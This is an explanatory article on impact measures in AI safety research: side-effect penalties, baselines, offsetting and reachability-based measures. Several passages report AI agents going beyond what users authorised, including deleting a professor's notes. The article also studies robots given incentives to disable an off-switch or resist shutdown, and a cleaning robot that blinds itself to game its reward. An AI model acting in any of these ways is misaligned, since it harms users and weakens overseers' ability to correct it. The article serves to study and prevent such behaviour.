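# Impact measures for AI systems: penalising side effects without making the system inert

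## Why designers penalise side effects

An impact measure scores how much an AI system's actions change the world. Designers subtract that score from the system's reward, which gives the system a reason to leave alone the many things that nobody thought to protect. The idea took shape in AI safety research in the mid-2010s, and most work on it concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. A recurring difficulty is that a penalty strong enough to prevent harm may leave the system doing nothing. Researchers also disagree over whether the penalty should be a fixed rule or evidence about what people want, which further evidence could overturn.

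### The robot and the vase

The standard example is a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to the purple door on the far side of a room. A vase stands on the direct path, and she forgets to mention it. In the version in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), the robot earns reward only for being at the door. A robot that maximises this reward walks over the vase.

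Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process. In this model, a state describes the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is a move the robot can make in that state, such as stepping left or pausing. The reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Most versions also discount future rewards, so a reward counts for a little less with each step the robot takes to reach it.

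For example, the robot might get a reward of 1 for reaching the door, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The path through the vase might take five steps, and the path around it seven. At the start, the direct path is then worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the longer path is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The first step towards the vase has the higher Q-value, so the robot takes it. A penalty for breaking the vase, worth 0.12 at the start, would have reversed the choice, but the designer left the vase out of the reward function.

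*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) attributes side effects mainly to objectives that cover only one aspect of a large environment. Such an objective gives no weight to the other aspects, so a system that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

The specified reward is the reward function that the designer writes down. The true reward is what the designer wants, including everything left unsaid, and in Alice's house it also penalises broken vases. A side effect is a change that the system causes but its task did not call for. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on several impact measures, defined it similarly on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need to achieve its objective. Breaking a vase is a side effect because the robot could have walked round it.

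Under this definition, a side effect may be bad, neutral or welcome. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) classes a side effect as negative if it reduces the value that the system could still achieve under the true reward. This test is hard to apply because the system does not have the true reward.

Side effects differ from reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and disables its own vision so that it won't find any. The robot in Alice's room, by contrast, completes its intended task of reaching the door. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) also distinguish side effects that come from the reward function from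 damage that a system does while it is still learning. They imagine an oracle that finds the optimal policy for the reward as written. If that policy would still cause the damage, the damage comes from the reward function. The broken vase is a case of this kind, so better training would not prevent it, and a more capable learner would only find the path through the vase sooner.

### Saying what must stay the same

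A designer can protect a single vase by adding a penalty for breaking it to the robot's reward. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could cause many other kinds of damage, such as shorting an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and no designer can expect to list and penalise every possible disruption.

Shah et al. and Lindner et al. both connect this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to represent actions in logic. A description of a robot moving a block has to state that the block's position changes, but this doesn't determine whether the block is still red or whether the other blocks are where they were. The programmer must also state everything that stays the same, which is a far longer list than what changes. Software verification has its own version of the problem, in which a specification must state which quantities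 a program leaves unchanged.

Omissions from a reward function are similar to omissions from a logical description, but worse. If the description omits the colour of the block, the colour is unknown, but if the reward function omits the vase, the system acts as if the vase has no value.

Lindner and colleagues split the reward into two parts. The task part covers what the designer built the system to do, and the environment part covers how the system should behave in its surroundings whatever the task. Designers specify the task part reasonably well because they have been thinking about the task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, so most mistakes occur there. In practice, a designer writes a reward, watches what the system does, patches the reward and tries again, but the next new situation may still reveal another side effect that the reward doesn't penalise.

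Recent tests of coding agents, which are AI systems that run commands and edit files on a user's computer, show that they can overstep when a request doesn't state its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that held some rubbish files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. They ran each task in two versions, which differed only in whether they included text declaring what the agent had permission to touch. On these paired tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with the declaration, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. Qu and colleagues draw a conclusion about test design: an agent given the declaration matches text and no longer has to infer any limits. The result also matters to designers because the written boundary provided the protection, and most requests don't include one.

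The gap between what people ask for and what they want persists in today's AI systems. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported that agents built on four AI models went outside what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. Setting the models to reason harder barely changed the rate (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In another case, a law professor asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of notes, which he later recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026). That deletion looks more like a mistake than a shortcut, and such agents follow instructions in ordinary language, not a reward function written by the user. Neither report is evidence that an impact penalty would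 close the gap.

### The general formula

An impact penalty attacks the environment part of the reward wholesale. The designer gives up on listing what must stay the same and charges the system for change in general. Lindner and colleagues show that most published proposals fit one formula:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world, R_spec is the specified reward, and R is the reward the system ends up pursuing. The remaining symbols are the three choices the designer must make.

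The baseline, b, is the state or course of events that the designer compares the system's effects with. It could be the room as the robot found it, or as it would be now if the robot had stood still.

The deviation measure, d, quantifies the difference between the actual state and the baseline. It could count the objects that have moved, or the situations that the robot can no longer bring about. A broken vase adds a lot to the second count, because it rules out every situation in which the vase is intact.

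The penalty weight, λ ≥ 0, sets how much each unit of deviation counts against the reward. There is no penalty when λ is zero, and the agent scores best by doing nothing if λ is high enough.

The formula also requires the system to predict what an action will do, so that it can compare the action with a baseline. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) therefore lists a prediction model as a third component, beside the baseline and the measure. If a robot does not foresee that an action will make the vase fall, the penalty will not deter it from that action.

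Amodei and colleagues give two reasons for penalising change in general, even though many changes are harmless. First, side effects are probably negative on average, because they disrupt surroundings that people may already have arranged to suit themselves. Second, side effects are far more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a penalty that works for one might work for the other. Designers could then solve much of the problem once, instead of separately for every reward function.

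The approach works in Alice's room. Shah and colleagues penalised a robot for any departure from the features of the starting state, and it went round the vase without being told to. The success is limited, though, because the features used to describe the room included the number of broken vases, along with the carpets and the doors, so somebody had already decided that vases were worth counting. With a penalty on change, designers don't need to say how bad each change is, but they still have to decide which features to include.

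### Two aims

People have wanted impact penalties for two different purposes, and the formula is the same for both.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015, usually cited as 2017), Armstrong and Levinstein were concerned with catastrophe. They start from goals that look harmless but become dangerous once the system is powerful enough. A system told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and one told to cure a person's cancer could kill the patient, since that destroys the cancer cells too. The usual remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal, but a more powerful system needs more of them. Armstrong and Levinstein propose keeping the goal simple and limiting the system's effect on the world, so that it makes a few more paperclips or filters a few more messages and otherwise disturbs nothing.

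Their version of the formula is U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ serves the same purpose as λ. They put an upper bound on u, which the system can easily approach, but no bound on R. If u were unbounded, enough paperclips could outweigh any amount of disruption. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To make the comparison well defined, they imagine the start-up signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Low impact then means that the world in which the signal got through is not too different from the world in which it was blocked.

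Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is philosophical, with some formulas and no experiments, but Krakovna credits it with introducing the comparison with inaction that later measures rely on. Armstrong and Levinstein also recognised the opposite danger early. They ask both how to keep a system's impact small and how to keep it from being so small that people can't get useful work out of the system.

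Amodei and colleagues hoped, more modestly, to prevent or at least bound the incidental harm a system could do. They focused on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and deliberately set aside extreme scenarios because they thought arguments about superintelligence tend to become speculative and imprecise. They presented the "impact regularizer" as one of several approaches to side effects, alongside learning such a penalty from many tasks and making the system uncertain about its own reward. They also expressed the idea in terms of reinforcement learning, using states, policies and distances between them, which later researchers could turn into code.

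Krakovna holds that the two purposes belong together. In the familiar story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, the loss of the Earth is a side effect of making paperclips, just as the broken vase is a side effect of crossing the room. She describes the research as "minimalistic value alignment" because human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a general rule such as low impact might be easier to capture and could rule out the worst outcomes even if the system does not do quite what people want. Naiff and Goel express the same hope with a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI must place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else. Low-impact research is concerned with the requirement to do nothing else, rather than with making the strawberries, which would take abilities far beyond current technology.

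One measure may not serve both purposes, despite the shared definition. To prevent ordinary damage, a measure has to make fine distinctions, such as between a scratched vase and a smashed one or a moved chair and a broken one, but a designer can accept occasional mistakes if the system remains useful. A measure for preventing catastrophe could be quite coarse, since the end of human life is a large change on almost any scale that includes people. But it has to keep working against a system that can search for ways around it, and even one failure may be unacceptable. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that being confident of constraining a superintelligent system would require watching millions, if not billions, of separate variables. A good result in a room with a vase is therefore direct evidence that a measure can prevent ordinary damage. It is evidence about preventing catastrophe only if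 the measure keeps working as the system becomes more capable, which can't be tested in a small room.

### A delivery robot

The three choices interact, as an invented example shows. A delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a room. It can wait, take a detour that harms nothing, or take a shortcut that breaks a vase. The specified reward is higher for faster delivery and doesn't account for the vase. The baseline is the robot waiting, so waiting has a deviation of zero on any measure. A discriminating deviation measure scores the broken vase well above the detour's small disturbances, while a crude one responds to any movement by the robot and scores the two routes almost the same.

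| Option | Specified reward | Deviation (discriminating measure) | Deviation (crude measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Shortcut that breaks the vase | 10 | 6 | 6 |

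## Choosing the baseline: compared with what?

In the delivery example, the baseline was the robot waiting, which was easy to define because the robot made only one decision. On a longer task, the robot acts many times, people and machines around it act too, and the designer has to say when the waiting begins. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argued in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a poor choice of baseline creates bad incentives. Some baselines give the robot a reason to prevent changes made by people or nature, which the paper calls interference. Others give it a reason to undo its own work, which the paper calls offsetting.

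### Three baselines on one timeline

Most of the research compares three baselines. Each one supplies a state of the world to set beside the actual state at step t.

The starting state is the world as the robot found it at step 0. This baseline stays the same however long the task lasts.

The inaction-from-the-start baseline is the world as it would be at step t if the robot had done nothing since step 0. People still act and natural processes continue in this imagined world, so the baseline changes over time.

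Stepwise inaction is the state the world would be in at step t if the robot had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing for one step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline, which isolates the effect of the latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the differences with a vase on a conveyor belt. The robot earns a reward for taking the vase off. Suppose the vase would otherwise fall off the end and break at step 3, and the robot takes it off at step 1. The table shows what happens to the vase in each version of events.

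| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | On the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt |
| Starting state | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt |
| Inaction from the start | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt | Broken |
| Stepwise inaction | On the belt | On the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt |

The deviation at each step is the difference between the top row and the row for the chosen baseline. Stepwise inaction differs from the actual events only at step 1, when the robot moves the vase. The other two baselines differ from the actual events at every step from step 1 on.

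The designer also has to define "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the robot off for one step. Naiff and Goel suggest that it could be an empty string for a system that produces text. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which the AI never comes on, is stricter, because people may react even to an idle machine. They therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is running and only its decisions can make a difference. They concede that if the start-up signal failed, people would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon have the AI too.

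### Interference

The starting state works well as a baseline when the robot is the only source of change. Otherwise, this baseline penalises the robot for changes it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues point out that even the moving hands of a clock count as a deviation.

Krakovna and colleagues showed the effect of this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The robot has to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so a robot with this baseline has a reason to knock the dish off. With either inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison too, so the robot isn't penalised for letting it happen.

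*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference formally. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so the robot's score comes only from the term meant to prevent side effects. Let W(π) be the total discounted score of a policy π from the starting state, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if some policy π has W(π) > W(π′). A robot with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy. In the sushi restaurant, a robot with the starting state baseline and no task would still gain by removing the dish.

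### Offsetting

Inaction from the start passes that test, but it causes trouble when the robot's task makes a lasting difference. In the belt example, the vase breaks at step 3 in the imagined world but stays intact in the real one, so the measure keeps penalising the robot for having saved it.

For example, the robot might get a reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt and pay 0.05 for every step on which its vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken. If the task runs for another 18 steps, the penalties add up to 0.9 and the robot keeps only 0.1. It does better by collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. The vase then breaks, the two worlds match again, and the penalties stop. (The incentive disappears if the deviation measure doesn't penalise taking the vase off the belt.)

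Stepwise inaction removes the incentive because it penalises the rescue only once, at the same step as the reward. After that, the baseline contains a safe vase, so the robot gains nothing by breaking it. Turner and colleagues also see an advantage in how this baseline accounts for other people. Using the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world already suits people when the robot arrives, and using inaction from the start assumes that processes already under way at that point will make it suit them. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the robot.

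These advantages made this baseline the usual choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, on the grounds that it doesn't penalise a single action several times and gives no penalty for doing nothing.

### Delayed effects and rollouts

Stepwise inaction on its own misses delayed harm. Suppose a robot drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is in the air and still whole. By the time it hits the ground, the fall is part of the baseline. The vase would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at the last step, so the robot is never penalised for breaking it.

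The usual remedy is a rollout, a simulation of how events would continue from a given state. The designer runs one rollout from the state just after the robot's action and another from the baseline state, in which the robot did nothing at that step. In both, the robot does nothing from then on. In the dropped vase example, the vase breaks in one future and not in the other, so the robot is penalised for the breakage at the moment it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give less weight to distant ones.

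The correction can be large. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that people will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. They measure the impact of disabling the switch with an auxiliary reward, a reward function that the robot does not pursue and that only tracks what it could still achieve. Here the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the robot is running. With a discount factor of 0.996, a robot that runs forever collects 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. The total is 249 if it waits one step first, because the calculation assumes it will disable the switch at the next opportunity. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1. If the comparison is instead with a rollout in which the robot keeps doing nothing, people shut it down and the penalty is about 250.

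### The open door

A rollout can still give a misleading result for a plan that takes several steps, because it simulates the robot doing nothing after its current action. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that must open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the robot should close the door behind it.

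With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the robot has no reason to close the door. When it opens the door, the rollout shows the door staying open and the vase breaking, so the robot is penalised for a broken vase even if it plans to close the door. One step later, the open door and the coming breakage are part of the baseline, so leaving them alone adds no penalty. Closing the door is offsetting, since it undoes the robot's earlier action, and stepwise inaction removes the incentive for all offsetting.

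*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) gives a more dangerous version. A system driving a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. It incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on brings no further penalty, while braking probably would.

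The rollout therefore gets the penalty wrong twice. It penalises the robot in advance for harm that the robot could easily prevent, and then adds no penalty if the robot lets the harm happen. No penalty weight makes the robot close the door. With a high weight the robot may never leave the house, and with a low one it goes out and leaves the door open.

Lindner and colleagues compare the problem to a robot that can decide to jump but can't plan its landing. They suggest simulating what the robot's own policy would do after the current action, instead of simulating inaction. Naiff and Goel consider a related compromise, in which the robot chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and the designer compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The robot would then get credit for closing the door if it did so within that period. It would also have some incentive for unwanted offsetting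 during the period, and the comparison would miss any later harm. Naiff and Goel think this may be acceptable, because undoing a recent change usually does little damage. Undoing an old one is riskier, since people may have made decisions that depend on it.

Another criticism of stepwise inaction is that it makes a system time-inconsistent, meaning that the system would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. Stuart Armstrong, who found this flaw in impact penalties, traces it in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) to penalties that involve optimising over the system's own possible policies, such as one that measures what the robot could still achieve, rather than to a baseline that resets at every step. Changing the baseline alone would therefore not fix the flaw.

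### Keeping only the useful kind

A robot that opened a door on its way to the shop should close it, but a robot that took a vase off a conveyor belt to save it should not put it back. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the difference is whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop.

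Their 2020 paper recommends inaction from the start as the baseline, which gives the robot a reason to close the door, and relies on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The designer rewards the robot for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. With a reward of 1 per step and a penalty of 0.05, the robot gains 0.95 for each step that it leaves the vase alone. They argue that this is a reasonable demand, because the designer only has to describe what the finished task looks like.

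Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the robot pursue the finished state regardless of side effects. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward along the way. And a robot that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. The last objection matters most if the penalty is meant to prevent catastrophe, because the reward that prevents offsetting would weaken another safeguard.

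For tasks with occasional rewards, Vika proposes an inaction baseline that restarts each time the robot earns a reward. This handles both examples. Taking the vase off the belt earns a reward, so the new baseline starts with the vase safe. Opening the door earns nothing, so the robot is still compared with one that stayed at home with the door shut. But if the robot earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step, which is the same as stepwise inaction.

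Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The robot could undo its effects, except those that follow from reaching the goal. This closely matches the distinction between the vase and the door, but somebody has to supply the graph, and the proposal does not yet cover tasks without a clear goal state.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline also causes a practical problem, because the penalty then depends on how many steps have passed. The same room can bring different penalties at different times, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. Vika suggests computing one penalty at the beginning, by simulating the robot's whole plan and comparing it with a simulation of doing nothing. That would also give proper credit for closing the door. However, the system would need a complete model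 of its environment, while an ordinary inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens when the robot stands still.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that for a system driving a car on a motorway, it probably means a crash. Stepwise inaction always compares the car with one whose driver has just let go of the wheel. In a bend, that second car crashes, so crashing has a deviation of zero and steering counts as a large change. Inaction from the start avoids this if the car was parked at step 0, but not if the system took over from a human driver at speed.

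Krakovna and colleagues reply in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out events that the system did not cause, so a bad default outcome is still not a side effect of the system's actions. This is a good defence of inaction from the start, where the default is a world without the system. It is weaker for stepwise inaction, because the system itself may have brought the car up to speed. It also doesn't suit the handover, since the realistic default there is that the human keeps driving.

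A designer can replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy takes time and isn't always possible, and they consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens, and measuring the system against that. The human can also serve as the reference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for systems that can hand any decision to a person, where the reference is the expected performance of a system that always does so. The proposal concerns performance rather than side effects, but the same reference would suit the car that changes drivers at speed.

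Recent work on AI agents often lets the baseline vary with the situation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action that an agent proposes. The penalty is the difference between these scores and those for a baseline action. The baseline can be the action that does least harm on a known metric, the one whose scores vary least between overseers, or doing nothing. The method raises the penalty weight after harmful outcomes, and at a high enough weight the agent always takes the baseline action. The choice of baseline is therefore critical, because if the baseline for a driving agent is to let go of the wheel, raising the weight makes a crash more likely.

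For agents that act on outside systems, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares each action with the alternative that preserves its intent but commits the outside world least. If an agent is about to send an email, the baseline might be saving it as a draft. A contract fixes this baseline in advance, so the operator cannot choose a convenient comparison after seeing the price.

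### Comparing probabilities instead of single histories

All of these baselines normally compare one course of events with another. When small causes have large effects, almost any action seems to change a great deal, and penalising those changes can leave a system inert. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many other small things could have swung the result.

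They instead compare the probability distribution over outcomes if the AI is on with the distribution if it is off. If Alice had a 50% chance of winning in both cases, the breakfast had no predictable impact, even though it decided the election. An AI that set out to elect her might raise her chance to 95%, which would show up in the comparison.

The distributions can't cover the world in every detail, because a complete description includes whether the AI is running, so no single world is possible both with it and without it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group worlds that match on a large set of chosen variables. Lindner and colleagues took up the idea in 2021 to average out disturbances that the system did not cause, and knew of no impact measure that had implemented it.

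However, averaging can hide harm. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot in a room with a vase. A person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks the vase over. The robot should neither prevent these accidents nor break the vase itself. But if it prevented every accident and broke the vase itself one time in ten, the probability of a broken vase would still be 10%, so comparing probabilities would show no impact. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion without the robot's actions. They can do this in a simulator by replaying the same random events, but they do not know how to do it in the real world. Comparing distributions therefore suits effects that nobody could foresee, but it is a poor way to decide who broke a particular vase.

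### Matching the baseline to the task

A designer can choose a baseline by the kind of task, and then watch for the behaviour that shows it was the wrong choice.

| Kind of task | Baseline to try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot changes its surroundings | Starting state | It blocks or reverses changes made by others |
| Others act too, and the finished task is easy to describe | Inaction from the start, with a reward for as long as the task stays done | It undoes its own result, or resists being switched off |
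| Others act too, and rewards are rare, single events | Inaction, restarted at each reward | It stops clearing up after itself when rewards become frequent |
| Short actions that need no clearing up | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | It leaves doors open, or refuses plans whose early steps look harmful on their own |
| Continuous control, such as driving | A policy known to be safe, or handing over to a person | The penalty rises when it brakes or steers to avoid harm |
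| Small causes have large, unpredictable effects | Probability distributions | It causes harm that matches the usual accident rate |

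## Measuring how much the world has changed

The deviation measure compares the current state with the baseline the designer has chosen. A good measure should give a broken vase a higher number than a moved chair, and a hundred broken vases a higher number still.

### Distance between descriptions

The simplest measures describe each state with a list of numbers, called features, and calculate how far apart the two lists are. Naiff and Goel set this out using Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, in which the list might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. If φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, one possible measure is the largest difference in any single feature:

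d(s, b) = max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|

When chance affects either state, the measure takes the expected value of this maximum. Other versions add up the differences across all the features.

The same change can measure as larger or smaller depending on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a robot moves a chair by two metres and breaks a vase. If the features are the chair's position in metres and the number of broken vases, the chair's position differs by 2 and the number of broken vases by 1. If the designer switches to centimetres, the chair's difference becomes 200. If the designer instead lists the position of every piece of the vase, a measure that adds up the differences may count the vase for more than the chair. The designer can adjust the units until the numbers look right, but that means deciding how much each change matters, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

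A more detailed description doesn't help, because every action rearranges vast numbers of atoms. Restricting the description to large objects doesn't help either. Naiff and Goel repeat Stuart Armstrong's argument about an AI that calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side. Within a billion years, this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that the designer has to specify which features matter to people.

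Distance also doesn't reflect whether anyone can undo a change. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, note that a penalty on changes of state doesn't distinguish moving a box from wedging it permanently in a corner. The box may have moved one square in both cases.

Naiff and Goel describe a refinement that Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. It penalises the robot at each step only for the change in its distance from the baseline since the previous step. If d_t is the distance at step t, the penalty for the next step is γd_{t+1} − d_t, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole task, the intermediate terms cancel and only the distance at the end remains. A robot that moves a chair to get past and then puts it back therefore receives no penalty overall. The measure still depends on the choice of features.

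### Relative reachability

Another approach is to measure what the robot could still do from each state. Wedging a box in a corner then counts as a bigger change than moving it along a wall, because it rules out more of what the robot could do later.

Krakovna and colleagues begin with the reachability of one state from another:

Reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from state x to state y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ_r is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r is 1, distance no longer matters, and a state's reachability is the robot's best chance of ever getting to it.

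The simplest measure built on this is unreachability, 1 − Reach(s, b), which rises as it becomes harder to get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. This is a serious problem when the task itself requires an irreversible action. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that a test of reversibility treats a broken egg and a kitchen fire alike.

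They also use a small grid in which a box blocks the robot's way. The robot can push the box down into a corner, where it stays, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push is fully reversible. The robot can push the box back from the right, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the starting state. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, so it gives the robot no reason to take the longer route.

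Relative reachability compares the two states by looking at every state that the robot might want to reach from them:

d_RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

Each term in the sum is the reachability that the robot has lost for one state x, and taking the maximum with 0 leaves out any gains. Dividing by |S|, the number of states, gives the average loss. Pushing the box into the corner now receives a larger penalty than pushing it to the right, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

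For example, a flat might have two rooms and one vase. The robot is in the left or the right room, and the vase is whole or broken, which makes four states. In the baseline state, the robot is in the left room and the vase is whole. The table shows what happens if the robot breaks the vase, with γ_r set to 1.

| State x | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability after the breakage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
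| Left room, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right room, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left room, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right room, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot could reach all four states before, since it was free to break the vase. Afterwards it can reach only two, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

If γ_r is 1, the robot incurs no penalty for walking into the other room, because it can walk back. If γ_r is 0.9, delays are penalised too. Suppose that changing rooms takes one step and that the robot can break the vase in one step from either room. The penalty for walking to the right-hand room is then 0.0475, because two of the four states are now one step further away. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.475, ten times as large.

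The formula can penalise breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one. Suppose the flat has a hundred vases that nobody can mend, and γ_r is 1 again. Breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second makes half of the rest unreachable, for a total of 0.75, and breaking all hundred brings the total to almost exactly 1. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine has little reason to spare it.

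Krakovna and colleagues name two other gaps in the formula. First, it gives every state the same weight, although people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. The researchers suggest using different weights, which a system could learn from human feedback. Second, the formula measures how hard a state is to reach only by the time it takes, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would do great damage.

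Empowerment, a concept from information theory, measures how much a robot's actions can determine what happens next. Measuring this overall control might take less work than checking individual states, and Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Krakovna and colleagues add that an overall measure can miss substitutions. If a robot destroyed the sushi on a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, its empowerment might not change, but relative reachability would register the loss of every state that included the sushi.

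Checking individual states takes a lot of computation, because the exact calculation covers every pair of states. A world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than small grids. In their experiments, the robot starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other, then learns from each move that some states are connected. This shortcut assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. It also means the robot can't be penalised for losing access to a state it has never discovered. For larger worlds, they suggest using a representative sample of states.

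### Attainable utility preservation

Unlike relative reachability, which compares states, attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares how well a robot could pursue many different goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, who introduced AUP, reason that an action with a large effect usually changes this ability. For instance, a factory robot that spills paint makes it harder to achieve any goal that requires a clean floor.

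The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N. The robot learns a Q-value for each one, and the penalty adds up how far these achievable values differ between taking action a and doing nothing, written ∅:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The designer then divides the penalty by a scale. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the total that the robot could achieve after doing nothing:

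SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The robot maximises the specified reward minus the scaled penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R_spec(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose the delivery robot has three auxiliary rewards. Its shortcut breaks the vase and takes it close to its charger.

| Auxiliary reward | Achievable value after waiting | Achievable value after the shortcut | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway clear | 10 | 10 | 0 |
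| Flowers on display | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Close to the charger | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The robot could still display the flowers in a jug, so the second value falls only to 3. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 and the scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the normalised penalty is 6/20 = 0.3. If only losses counted, the normalised penalty would be 3/20 = 0.15.

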